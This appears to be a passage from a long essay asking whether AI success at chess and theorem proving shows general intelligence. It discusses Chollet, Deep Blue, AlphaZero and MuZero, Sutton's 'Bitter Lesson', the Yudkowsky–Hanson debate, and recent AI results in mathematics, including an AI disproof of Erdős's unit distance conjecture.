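| Scope | The range of tasks the system can learn | None beyond chess | Theorems, usually in one formal language |
| Skill | How well it does the task after training | World-champion level | High on many theorems |
| Priors | The share of a solution present before training | Nearly everything | The search method and the rules of the language |
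| Experience | Relevant information in training that is new to the system | Very little | Human proofs and its own graded attempts |
| Generalisation difficulty | The share of a solution that neither the priors nor the simplest program that did perfectly in training supplies | Close to zero | Depends on how far a theorem is from the training material |

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task. One starts with 10% of the solution, gets 30% from training and works out the other 60%, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 on Chollet's measure. The other starts with 90%, gets 5% from training and works out 5%, so it scores about 0.05. The first scores almost 30 times as high, although both are equally skilled. These figures are invented, and nobody can calculate real ones exactly, because the definitions rely on the length of the shortest possible program for a task, which no general procedure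 can find.

Chollet classes Deep Blue among systems that consist entirely of hard-coded priors, which he considers no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. Calling Deep Blue entirely hard-coded is a slight exaggeration, because its pawn-shelter weights were tuned automatically.

EQP does badly on this measure too. Its inference rules were built in, and it learned nothing from its fourteen searches, although McCune did. A learned prover does better because it acquires much of its skill in training, but it may need an enormous amount of experience to do so. The number of theorems it has proved does not show how efficiently it learned.

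The measure seems to leave out discovery, though. EQP found a proof that no one, including its makers, had found before, yet it gets no credit because it searched rather than learned. Anyone who thinks discovery is a large part of intelligence will find that odd. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's paper in dialogue form, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it. Chollet does not claim to have the one true definition either. His argument about buying skill still holds, because it needs only the weaker claim that skill at a known task is poor evidence of ability at unknown ones.

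### Answers that a machine can check

If developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more experience, mathematics is one of the easiest fields in which to do so, because a proof assistant can grade a prover's attempts. why-how's anonymous essay *Why AI runs away in verifiable domains* argues that AI has improved fastest in mathematics and programming because training needs feedback, which requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Checking can be very quick. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that by the time he woke up, someone had already checked it in the proof assistant Lean.

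Several writers in 2026 concluded that success in mathematics is weak evidence of general intelligence. In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, Kucharski responds to start-ups that claim a machine that masters mathematical reasoning can master intelligence. He objects that many important decisions have no provably right answer. He gives the example of the Prussian legal code of 1794, which tried to cover every situation in more than 17,000 articles. Judges still met cases it didn't resolve and had to rely on their own interpretation. Even in programming, a test can show that a statistical model runs and produces the expected output, but someone still has to decide whether its assumptions are defensible.

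Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, sorted the models' results into counterexamples, such as the Jacobian one, and new uses of known techniques. He thought they took real creativity, of the same kind that had made AI systems strong at Go, but that none required an extensive new theory. He expected AI to develop such theories, probably sooner rather than later. The essay dates from August, when Anthropic had published only an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, so it does not cover whether the proof that followed in November fits his two categories.

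Others think theorem provers fall short in the parts of mathematics that no proof checker grades. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis distinguishes "official math", a formal system in which every step is valid or invalid, from "secret math", which includes the reasons people invented the system and the mental techniques they use to extend it. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged to The Washington Post (2026) that he works on a problem as part of a broader programme, whereas the models "don't have broader agendas" and are weak at understanding why they do what they do.

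Yet Bubeck thinks mathematics is a good route to general intelligence. According to The Decoder, he argues that a single mistake makes a long proof fail, so a system that can write one must be able to find and correct its own errors, which would be useful in any field. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the main obstacle to automating mathematical research was the length of the tasks, as it was for everything else, and that he saw nothing "special about math in this regard".

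I think checkability explains a good deal about why progress came first in mathematics, but much less about what the models learned there. A checker can reject a bad proof, but it doesn't supply the idea for a good one. People also learn faster from prompt and accurate feedback, and nobody concludes from this that their reasoning is narrow. The argument does justify caution about forecasts, because success where a machine can grade the answers is weak evidence of success where people can't agree on them.

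### Has someone moved the goalposts?

The obvious reply to all this is the complaint that McCorduck recorded: whenever a machine meets the standard for intelligence, critics change the standard.

The history gives this reply some support. In 1956 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years computers would beat the world chess champion and prove new mathematical theorems. Computers took about forty years, and did both within a few months of each other. By then many people already thought less of chess as a sign of intelligence. In a newsgroup post that Dubuque reproduces, McDermott summarised opinions the New York Times collected after Deep Blue lost its match in February 1996. Simon thought Deep Blue was intelligent, but most of the others concluded that chess, contrary to expectation, required no intelligence.

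Theorem provers received similar treatment. In 1991 the New York Times published Gina Kolata's article "Computers Still Can't Do Beautiful Mathematics". Wos (1993) circulated it with a rebuttal in *In response*. Five years later the Times reported that EQP's proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". It also said that the conjectures computers had proved before were easy. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* objected that many of those earlier proofs had been quite difficult.

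Whether it is fair to accuse a critic of moving the goalposts depends on what the critic believed beforehand. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, defined AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Anyone who held that view and then dismissed Deep Blue or EQP had moved the goalposts. But John McCarthy, also a founder, wanted machines to do tasks they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for. Neither Deep Blue nor EQP came close to that. McDermott's demand for breadth and Chollet's demand for efficient learning belong to this older tradition, so the accusation fails against them.

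Critics can also honestly give up a test that turns out not to work. Chess was such a test, and Deep Blue's builders have explained in detail how their machine passed it. McCune likewise published EQP's settings and inference rules. Explanations like these entitle a critic to say that a machine got round the need for intelligence. A large neural network is much harder to explain because nobody can read its workings off from its weights, so a critic who says "it's only a trick" may just be guessing.

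The view is weakest when applied to general-purpose models. Nature reported in 2026 that many of the advances in mathematics had come from systems based on models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, without special mathematical training. Such a model can discuss the proof it has just written, which is one of the things McDermott said Deep Blue could not do with its games. A critic who relied on his argument in 1997 and now asks for something else needs to explain why the standard has changed.

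Chollet's version of this view is harder to refute. He wrote in 2019 that adding tasks to a test does not make it a measure of flexibility if the developers know the tasks in advance, because they can prepare the system for each one. A model's breadth might therefore be a large collection of skills that its developers trained into it separately. Testing this would require giving the model tasks that are new to both it and its developers, and measuring how much help it needs to learn them.

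## The view that a method needing little domain knowledge is general

Chollet objected that the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to its engineers. That objection applies much less to a program that teaches itself to play. In 2017 DeepMind gave AlphaZero little more than the rules of chess, and after a few hours of training it was outplaying a hand-built champion program. The same training procedure also produced programs that beat champions at Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

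Some people think the kind of generality that matters is a method's ability to work with hardly any knowledge of a field, because such a method ought to work in many fields, mathematics included. On this view, a prover trained this way deserves credit that Deep Blue did not, even if it can only prove theorems.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's first Go champion, AlphaGo, learned partly from records of expert games and beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. According to VentureBeat (2018), lead researcher David Silver told reporters that this was only the start of an attempt to build one learning system for many games.

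Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reported that it beat the earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) gave the training time as three days.

AlphaGo Zero still used one fact about Go, that rotating or reflecting the board does not change who is winning. This let the program turn each training position into eight. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns only move forward. To cover chess and shogi as well, DeepMind removed this trick and called the result AlphaZero.

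### Choosing a move

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a tree search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value, which estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The value serves the same purpose as Deep Blue's evaluation function. The network receives the board as a stack of 8 × 8 grids, such as one for each type of piece on each side. No one programs in concepts such as the open file, and the network's weights start out random.

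AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of Deep Blue's full-width search. It runs many simulations, each of which starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the network has not evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the value to update a running average for every move along the path.

On the way down, the simulation always follows the move with the highest score under a formula. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give it with the constants they took over from AlphaZero, and with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

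```
score = Q + P × C × √T ÷ (1 + N)

Q = average value of the simulations that tried this move
P = probability the network gives this move
N = number of simulations that tried this move
T = number of simulations that tried any move from here
C = 1.25 + log((T + 19,653) ÷ 19,652), so about 1.25 in a small search
```

Suppose 25 simulations have already passed through a position with three legal moves. The numbers here are invented.

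| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 18 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

The next simulation follows B, which has had worse results than A so far but has been tried much less often. Say this simulation ends in a poor position worth 0.20. B's average drops to 0.45, its second term shrinks to 0.27 because N is now 6, and its score falls to 0.72. A still scores 0.78, so the simulation after that follows A. Most simulations therefore follow promising moves, while a few return to the others. In a match, AlphaZero plays whichever move the simulations tried most.

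Averaging also has an advantage over minimax, under which one badly misjudged position can decide the move. Silver and colleagues suggest that neural networks are prone to such errors and that averaging tends to cancel them out.

### Learning from its own games

During training AlphaZero plays both sides and runs 800 simulations for each move. For every position it records the share of simulations that went to each move (π) and, once the game is over, the result (z). Training then adjusts the network's weights so that its value (v) and its move probabilities (p) make this quantity smaller:

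```
(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty for large weights
```

Suppose the simulations split 400, 360 and 40 between moves A, B and C (50%, 45% and 5%), while the network had given them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities, p, equal the simulation shares, π, so training raises the probability of B and lowers those of A and C. If the player to move went on to win (z = 1) and the network had predicted 0.2, the first term is 0.64, and training raises the prediction.

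The search usually evaluates moves more accurately than the network alone because it looks ahead. By imitating the search, the network learns to produce immediately something close to what previously took 800 simulations. The next search then starts from a better network and finds better moves, and the whole process uses no human games.

AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate 44 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. On Chollet's measure, AlphaZero's need for so much practice may cancel out the credit it gets for starting with so little built-in knowledge.

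### Results against hand-built programs

DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, which at the time had a hand-written evaluation function much like Deep Blue's. The 2017 paper reported a short match. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published a version in the journal Science, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, which reported a longer match.

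| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's results | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Thinking time | One minute per move | Three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's speed | 80,000 positions a second | 60,000 positions a second |
| Stockfish's speed | 70 million positions a second | 60 million positions a second |

The second match is better evidence, since it was ten times longer and its time limits let Stockfish spend more time on difficult moves. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, while examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions. Deep Blue had examined positions roughly 2,000 times as fast as AlphaZero, which made up for much of the difference by choosing better which moves to look at.

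AlphaZero won 91% of its shogi games against the champion Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. The Go result tests how much the rotation trick had mattered, and AlphaZero apparently did not need it.

AlphaZero's training method was general, but each network it produced could play only one game. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights each time, so nothing learned in one game could help in another. The chess network takes 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares and gives probabilities for 4,672 moves. The shogi network takes 362 grids of 9 × 9 squares and covers 11,259 moves, including putting captured pieces back on the board, which chess does not allow. A shogi position would not fit into the chess network.

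### What people still supplied, and what MuZero removed

The 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues lists the domain knowledge that they left in:

1. The network's inputs and outputs have the same grid layout as the board.
2. The search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, to recognise when a game is over and to score it.
3. The rules also shape the inputs, which record things like castling rights and repeated positions, and the outputs, which represent the ways pieces can move.
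4. AlphaZero adds random noise to its move probabilities so that it will try unusual moves, and the typical number of legal moves in the game sets the form of the noise.
5. Chess and shogi games that go on too long count as draws.

This list is very short compared with Deep Blue's 8,000 patterns and 4,000 opening positions. The second item is the most substantial, and DeepMind's next program, MuZero, worked without it.

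MuZero replaces the rules inside the search with a learned network. The network converts the board into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a move, it produces the next hidden state, and from each hidden state it predicts move probabilities and a value. Training only requires these predictions to match what happened later in the game, so the hidden state doesn't have to correspond to a real board. The search can continue past checkmate, because MuZero learns to keep predicting the same result from there.

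Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. They also trained it on 57 Atari video games, where earlier programs that planned ahead had done poorly. On a scale where human testers score 100%, its median score was 2,041%, and it beat the previous best program on 42 of the 57 games.

The MuZero paper's claim that the system had no knowledge of the rules needs some qualification. MuZero learned from games in a simulator that enforced the rules and supplied the legal moves for the actual position, though not for the hypothetical positions in its search. Its input for board games was still laid out as a grid. For chess, the researchers also extended the input from the last 8 positions to the last 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly. That choice depended on knowing how chess games end in draws, such as after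 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument from results like these is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It starts from the falling cost of computation. Within a single research project, the available computing power hardly changes, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add human knowledge. This works for a while, and researchers find it satisfying. Over a longer period, computing power grows enormously, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on expertise. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that can use this growth. Built-in knowledge can also hinder them, because it tends to complicate a program.

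Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess is the least convincing. He presents Deep Blue as a victory of search over human knowledge, but its builders spent most of their effort putting human knowledge into it. Go fits his argument much better. Researchers had spent decades encoding Go expertise, and AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and became stronger than the versions that had used them.

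"The Bitter Lesson" is about which methods win, and someone could accept all of it without calling the winners general. It bears on generality because Sutton concludes that researchers should build in methods of discovery and leave out the discoveries. If nobody at DeepMind could have written down what AlphaZero knows about chess, the engineers' intelligence cannot fully explain its skill. This is a good answer to Chollet's complaint about Deep Blue, but it only supports crediting the training procedure. It does not show whether the trained player could do anything else.

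### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked inside AlphaZero's network for the same knowledge that grandmasters had given Deep Blue. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was one of the researchers.

They took positions from human games and calculated the value of many chess concepts for each one, such as how safe the king was, how freely the pieces could move, and the total score from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function. Then they ran the positions through AlphaZero's network and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each layer produced. For each concept, they trained a probe, which tried to predict the concept's value with a weighted sum of a small selection of those numbers. They kept the probes simple so that when one succeeded, the network had probably done most of the computation.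 As controls, they also trained probes on the raw board and on random targets.

Early in training, the probes accounted for almost none of the variation in Stockfish's score across positions. After 64,000 steps, probes on the middle layers accounted for over 75% of it. Many other concepts began to appear around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. In a separate analysis, AlphaZero's evaluations of positions early in training mostly followed the number of pieces on each side. King safety and mobility became important only later.

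In the 12 most extreme cases where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish handles such captures in its quiescence search. AlphaZero has no such search, so its network needs to account for captures itself.

A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present in the network, but the network may not use it, or may be tracking something else that usually goes with it. The probes also failed on several concepts, especially ones about pawns. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that such knowledge has to come from experts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later looked for concepts in AlphaZero that were absent from human games, and used puzzles to test whether four of the world's top grandmasters could learn them.

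### Stockfish gives up its hand-written evaluation

Stockfish later moved towards AlphaZero's approach. Its August 2020 post *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a small neural network that could replace the hand-written evaluation function. The network was fast enough to run on ordinary processors, partly because a chess move changes only a few of its inputs and the program can reuse the rest of the calculation. In a 60,000-game test, the version with the network won 24,193 games and lost 8,543, for 63% of the points. Both versions used the same kind of search, so the gain came from the evaluation. The developers deleted the hand-written function in Stockfish 16.1.

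This is probably the clearest evidence for Sutton in chess, since the old function came from years of expert work and testing. Human knowledge did not disappear from the program, though. The first networks learned from millions of positions scored by searches that presumably used the hand-written function, so they would have picked up some of the knowledge built into it. More recent training data comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish 18's developers used over 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated.

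Stockfish's developers also began choosing features again. Stockfish 18 has inputs for which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. The developers say both made the program stronger. Stockfish also still uses alpha-beta search with many refinements specific to chess, and it regularly wins the main computer championships. Sutton can reply that more computation will eventually make these features unnecessary too. For now, the strongest chess program combines learned weights with inputs chosen by people, and it is less general than AlphaZero.

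### Marcus on what was built in

DeepMind's papers described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought this was an exaggeration from the start. His *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) points out that programmers had supplied the tree search, the rules, the layout of the board, and convolution, a network design that detects the same patterns anywhere on the board. Many of the programmers were experienced in computer Go, and one was a European champion.

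Marcus pointed out that DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games had much less built in than AlphaZero, with no rules and no tree search. He suspected, without direct evidence, that it would have failed at Go. If so, AlphaZero's success shows the value of building in the right things. He also expected that a single system for both board games and Atari would need more built in than either program had.

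MuZero, published the following year, partly answers Marcus's objection. One algorithm handled both kinds of game, and its search did not need the rules. But it kept the tree search and the convolution and added a component for predicting the consequences of moves, so Marcus was arguably right about the machinery. The search also mattered much less on Atari than at Go. On Atari, MuZero's play was good even with one simulation per move and stopped improving at about 100, whereas at Go it kept improving with much longer searches.

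A better reply distinguishes built-in machinery from domain knowledge. Tree search and convolution contain no facts about chess, and programmers use both for many other purposes. Marcus's list refutes the claim that AlphaZero started as a blank slate, but not the claim that it needed little knowledge of any particular game.

Marcus's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that AlphaZero needed new training or programming to do things that anyone who has learned Go can do, such as play on a smaller board, try to lose on purpose or say whether a position is symmetrical. He thought its success showed only that the method would probably work for similar two-player games with no chance or hidden information, and that it would work less well on tasks less like them.

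Formal proof is fairly close to board games such as chess. But its steps do not come from a fixed list, as chess moves do, so DeepMind's prover AlphaProof added a language model to the style of training used for AlphaZero. Success at proof extends the method, but only to another field in which a computer can check the result.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about whether one AI system could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Hanson thought this unlikely because a capable system would need a vast amount of specialised knowledge and many components from different companies. Yudkowsky thought a better architecture could matter more than both.

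Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. DeepMind discarded all the knowledge of Go that players had accumulated over centuries, simplified the program and got a stronger player after three days of training. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but argued that if progress depended on accumulated expertise, it should not have been so fast even in one game.

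Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools, such as sorting algorithms, that beat people at particular tasks in a wide range of fields, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. In his experience, most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, so one more success with a simple tool was little help in understanding how to build a system as broad as a person or an economy.

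A method is not generally intelligent just because it can work without knowledge of its subject matter. A sorting algorithm contains no knowledge of any field and works equally well on surnames and prices, yet nobody thinks it reasons. The case for AlphaZero's training procedure is stronger, because it produces skills that its designers lacked, while a sorting algorithm does the same job every time.

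Hanson said the best evidence would be how complex the broadest capable systems turned out to be. General-purpose language models are now the obvious ones to examine. Their fairly simple architecture fits Yudkowsky's view. But they also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without that kind of accumulated knowledge.

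## The view that advanced mathematics takes general reasoning

Some of the hardest recent proofs have come from the broadest AI systems, which are the ones to examine under Hanson's argument. Many people therefore think these proofs are much better evidence of intelligence than Deep Blue's victory was.

Part of their argument is that a long proof takes planning, because one bad step ruins it. It may also take noticing that a problem resembles one in a distant field, which requires knowledge of that field. But people said similar things about chess in the 1970s, and Deep Blue won without most of the abilities they had in mind.

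The rest of the case is about the systems and is meant to answer the chess precedent. Deep Blue's engineers could use methods that work only in chess because they only wanted it to play chess. In remarks collected by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that for games such as Go and poker, researchers typically spend years on an AI that "masters one narrow domain and does little else". He said OpenAI's new model was different.

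### The 2025 and 2026 Olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and a correct answer earns little without a proof. Roughly the top 8% win gold medals.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The model worked within the students' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists graded them. Alexander Wei, who led the work, said the team had succeeded "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through general-purpose reinforcement learning and more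 test-time compute (computation used while the model works on a problem).

Proofs in ordinary language matter to this argument because Lean cannot grade them. Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu explained in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that earlier reasoning models did best on problems whose answers were easy to check, such as a single number. Grading a written proof takes judgement, as does most work outside mathematics. The model also gave no answer to problem 6. Wei took this as a sign that it could recognise when it did not know something, an ability that would be useful in any field.

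Google DeepMind (2025) reported the same score for an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model, and IMO coordinators officially graded its proofs. A year earlier, Google's specialised prover, AlphaProof, had needed up to three days to reach a silver-medal score. Google's preparation of Gemini was less general than the preparation OpenAI described for its own model. Google trained Gemini further on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions and some hints about IMO problems. Publicly available models were well behind at the time. The best scored just under 40% in *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new contests.

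Both companies scored exactly at the gold threshold. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, noted that 26 students did better and five had perfect scores. According to the Himalaya Times (2025), the organisers said they could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped the models.

The next year's results made the threshold irrelevant. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score. Xiaohongshu, which runs the social media app RedNote, said that it had allowed no human intervention and that the organisers had graded its model's work. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*,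 reported that the model was the lightest of a family of three. An investor, Deedy Das, gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math, and reported that each scored 42 points, which is also a perfect score.

Some general-purpose models remained far from that level. In tests published in Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026), GLM 5.2 scored 21, while the median human contestant scored 16.

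### The unit distance problem

Olympiad problems have known solutions, but in May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models had answered a question that had been open for 80 years.

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. A row of points one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance and each pair involves two points.

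Erdős found that a grid does better if the unit is not the spacing between neighbours. On a grid with spacing 1, the point (3, 4) is exactly 5 away from (0, 0). So are (4, 3), (5, 0) and their mirror images, which makes 12 points in all. If you shrink the grid until that distance becomes 1, each point away from the edge has 12 partners, and the grid has about 6n pairs. Some distances do better still:

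| Distance before shrinking | Its square | Partners of each inner point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 × 5 | 12 |
| √65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| √1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |

The useful primes are those one more than a multiple of 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. Each new one in the product doubles the number of partners. But the distances soon become so long that only an enormous grid can contain many of them. Erdős's best grids have about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, C/log log n shrinks towards zero, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n.

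Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, was about n^(4/3), which left a large gap. Noga Alon, a leading figure in combinatorial geometry, considered it fair to say that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem.

The model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed number δ greater than zero, there are arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. For grids, the extra exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows.

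OpenAI (2026) said that the proof came from a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, set up to search through proof strategies, or aimed at this problem. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Nine mathematicians then wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), with a simpler version of the proof and their opinions of it. They say that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

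### How the construction works

The proof uses algebraic number theory, which studies how numbers factorise in systems larger than the whole numbers. One such system is the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. They form a square grid if you plot a + bi at the point (a, b).

In the Gaussian integers, 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is the point (3, 4) from the shrunken grid and is exactly one unit from zero. Any number divided by its mirror image (the same number with the sign of i reversed) has size 1, so primes that split into mirror-image factors produce unit distances.

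Erdős in effect stayed with the Gaussian integers and used more and more primes. The new proof keeps the primes fixed and moves to larger and larger number systems, called number fields, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors. The simplified version in the companion paper needs only the prime 101:

1. Take a sequence of number fields in which 101 splits into f mirror-image pairs of factors, where f grows without limit.
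2. For each pair, divide k copies between the two factors. There are k + 1 ways to do this, so there are (k + 1)^f combinations for all the pairs together.
3. Sort the combinations into classes. Within a class, comparing one combination with the others gives numbers of size 1. For these fields there are at most B^f classes, where B is a fixed number, so some class contains at least ((k + 1)/B)^f combinations. If k is large enough, that number grows very quickly with f.
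4. Treat the field's numbers as a regular grid in 2f dimensions, take the grid points in a limited region, and project them onto the plane. The numbers of size 1 become steps between points one unit apart.

Step 3 depends on finding fields whose number of classes does not grow too fast. Number theorists already knew how to construct them, using work by Golod and Shafarevich.

The number of points and the number of unit pairs both grow exponentially with f, but the pairs grow faster. As an invented example, suppose that raising f by one multiplies the points by 1,000 and the pairs by 1,100. Since 1,100 is about 1,000^1.014, n points have about n^1.014 unit pairs, no matter how large f becomes.

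The advantage was tiny at first, with a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the companion paper's version. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) soon raised δ to 0.014, and others began refining the calculation, as in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026). Even at 0.014, n^δ reaches 10 only when there are about 10⁷¹ points. The result mattered because δ was greater than zero, which Erdős had conjectured was impossible.

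Researchers later translated the proof into Lean. The version in *Beyond the Library* (2026) has 14,831 lines and takes two older theorems as given.

### How mathematicians judged the disproof

Most of the nine mathematicians were very impressed, but they disagreed about what the proof showed. Arul Shankar thought it showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Shankar had read the model's working, which moved quickly through a wide range of mathematics, mostly in search of a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea.

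That idea was less obvious than it looks in hindsight. Will Sawin explains that the natural version of Erdős's construction gives the same result if you replace the Gaussian integers with any other single number field. A mathematician who tried a few fields would see no improvement and no reason to continue. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but he considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

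The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete, and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture instead. He thought a proof would probably have required a major new idea. But he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not say that this was what had happened.

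Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down, someone without them could try all 2^k possibilities, so finding the proof would take roughly 2^k steps plus the time needed to complete it. Ten bits give about a thousand possibilities, and 30 give about a billion. For this proof the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use number fields of increasing size. Gowers guessed that the full list would be fairly short. He thought experts would need a much longer list to reconstruct Guth and Katz's celebrated solution of a related problem, about how many different distances a set of points must have.

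He still called the disproof a milestone and said he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, without hesitation. He also bet that AI would soon solve problems that were harder to dismiss as easier than expected. Later results have confirmed his prediction. In September OpenAI published its models' solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the proof that Bastounis and colleagues compared with its Lean version. In November, as Aaronson reported, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians already believed. Gowers had been relieved not to see that kind of achievement in May, but Alpöge was working with the models, so his proof is weaker evidence of what they can do alone.

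Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, put this one on a top-ten list in April 2026 to show that not all of them were easy. He was surprised when a solution came a month later, but less so once he saw that the proof was a natural, though difficult, extension of Erdős's own method. To find it, a human would have had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously doubt the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know the relevant theory. Few people met all these conditions. Bloom credited the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a huge range of techniques.

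Bloom gave a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything about geometry. The proof showed that number theory had more to offer than they had suspected, but supplied no new geometric tools. He expected others to apply the idea elsewhere, and they soon did. In July 2026, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* used large number fields to settle another geometric question. Its author had been aiming for a weaker result and gave GPT-5.6 Pro full credit for the idea that led to the best possible one.

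Daniel Litt had been cautious after the 2025 Olympiad. In a comment that Willison reposted, he pointed out that good mathematical research takes months or years, and listed long-term planning and unclear rewards among the likely obstacles. In May 2026 he called the disproof the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself, rather than as a sign of things to come. But he counted the problem among a small group of well-known ones that turned out to have short, clever solutions. He also noted that mathematicians choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results had come from going through lists of problems and solving some of them.

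The strongest reservation came from Melanie Matchett Wood. Nobody had given the experts behind the companion paper a reason to look for a counterexample, and she believed they would have found one if they had spent as long looking as they spent studying the model's proof.

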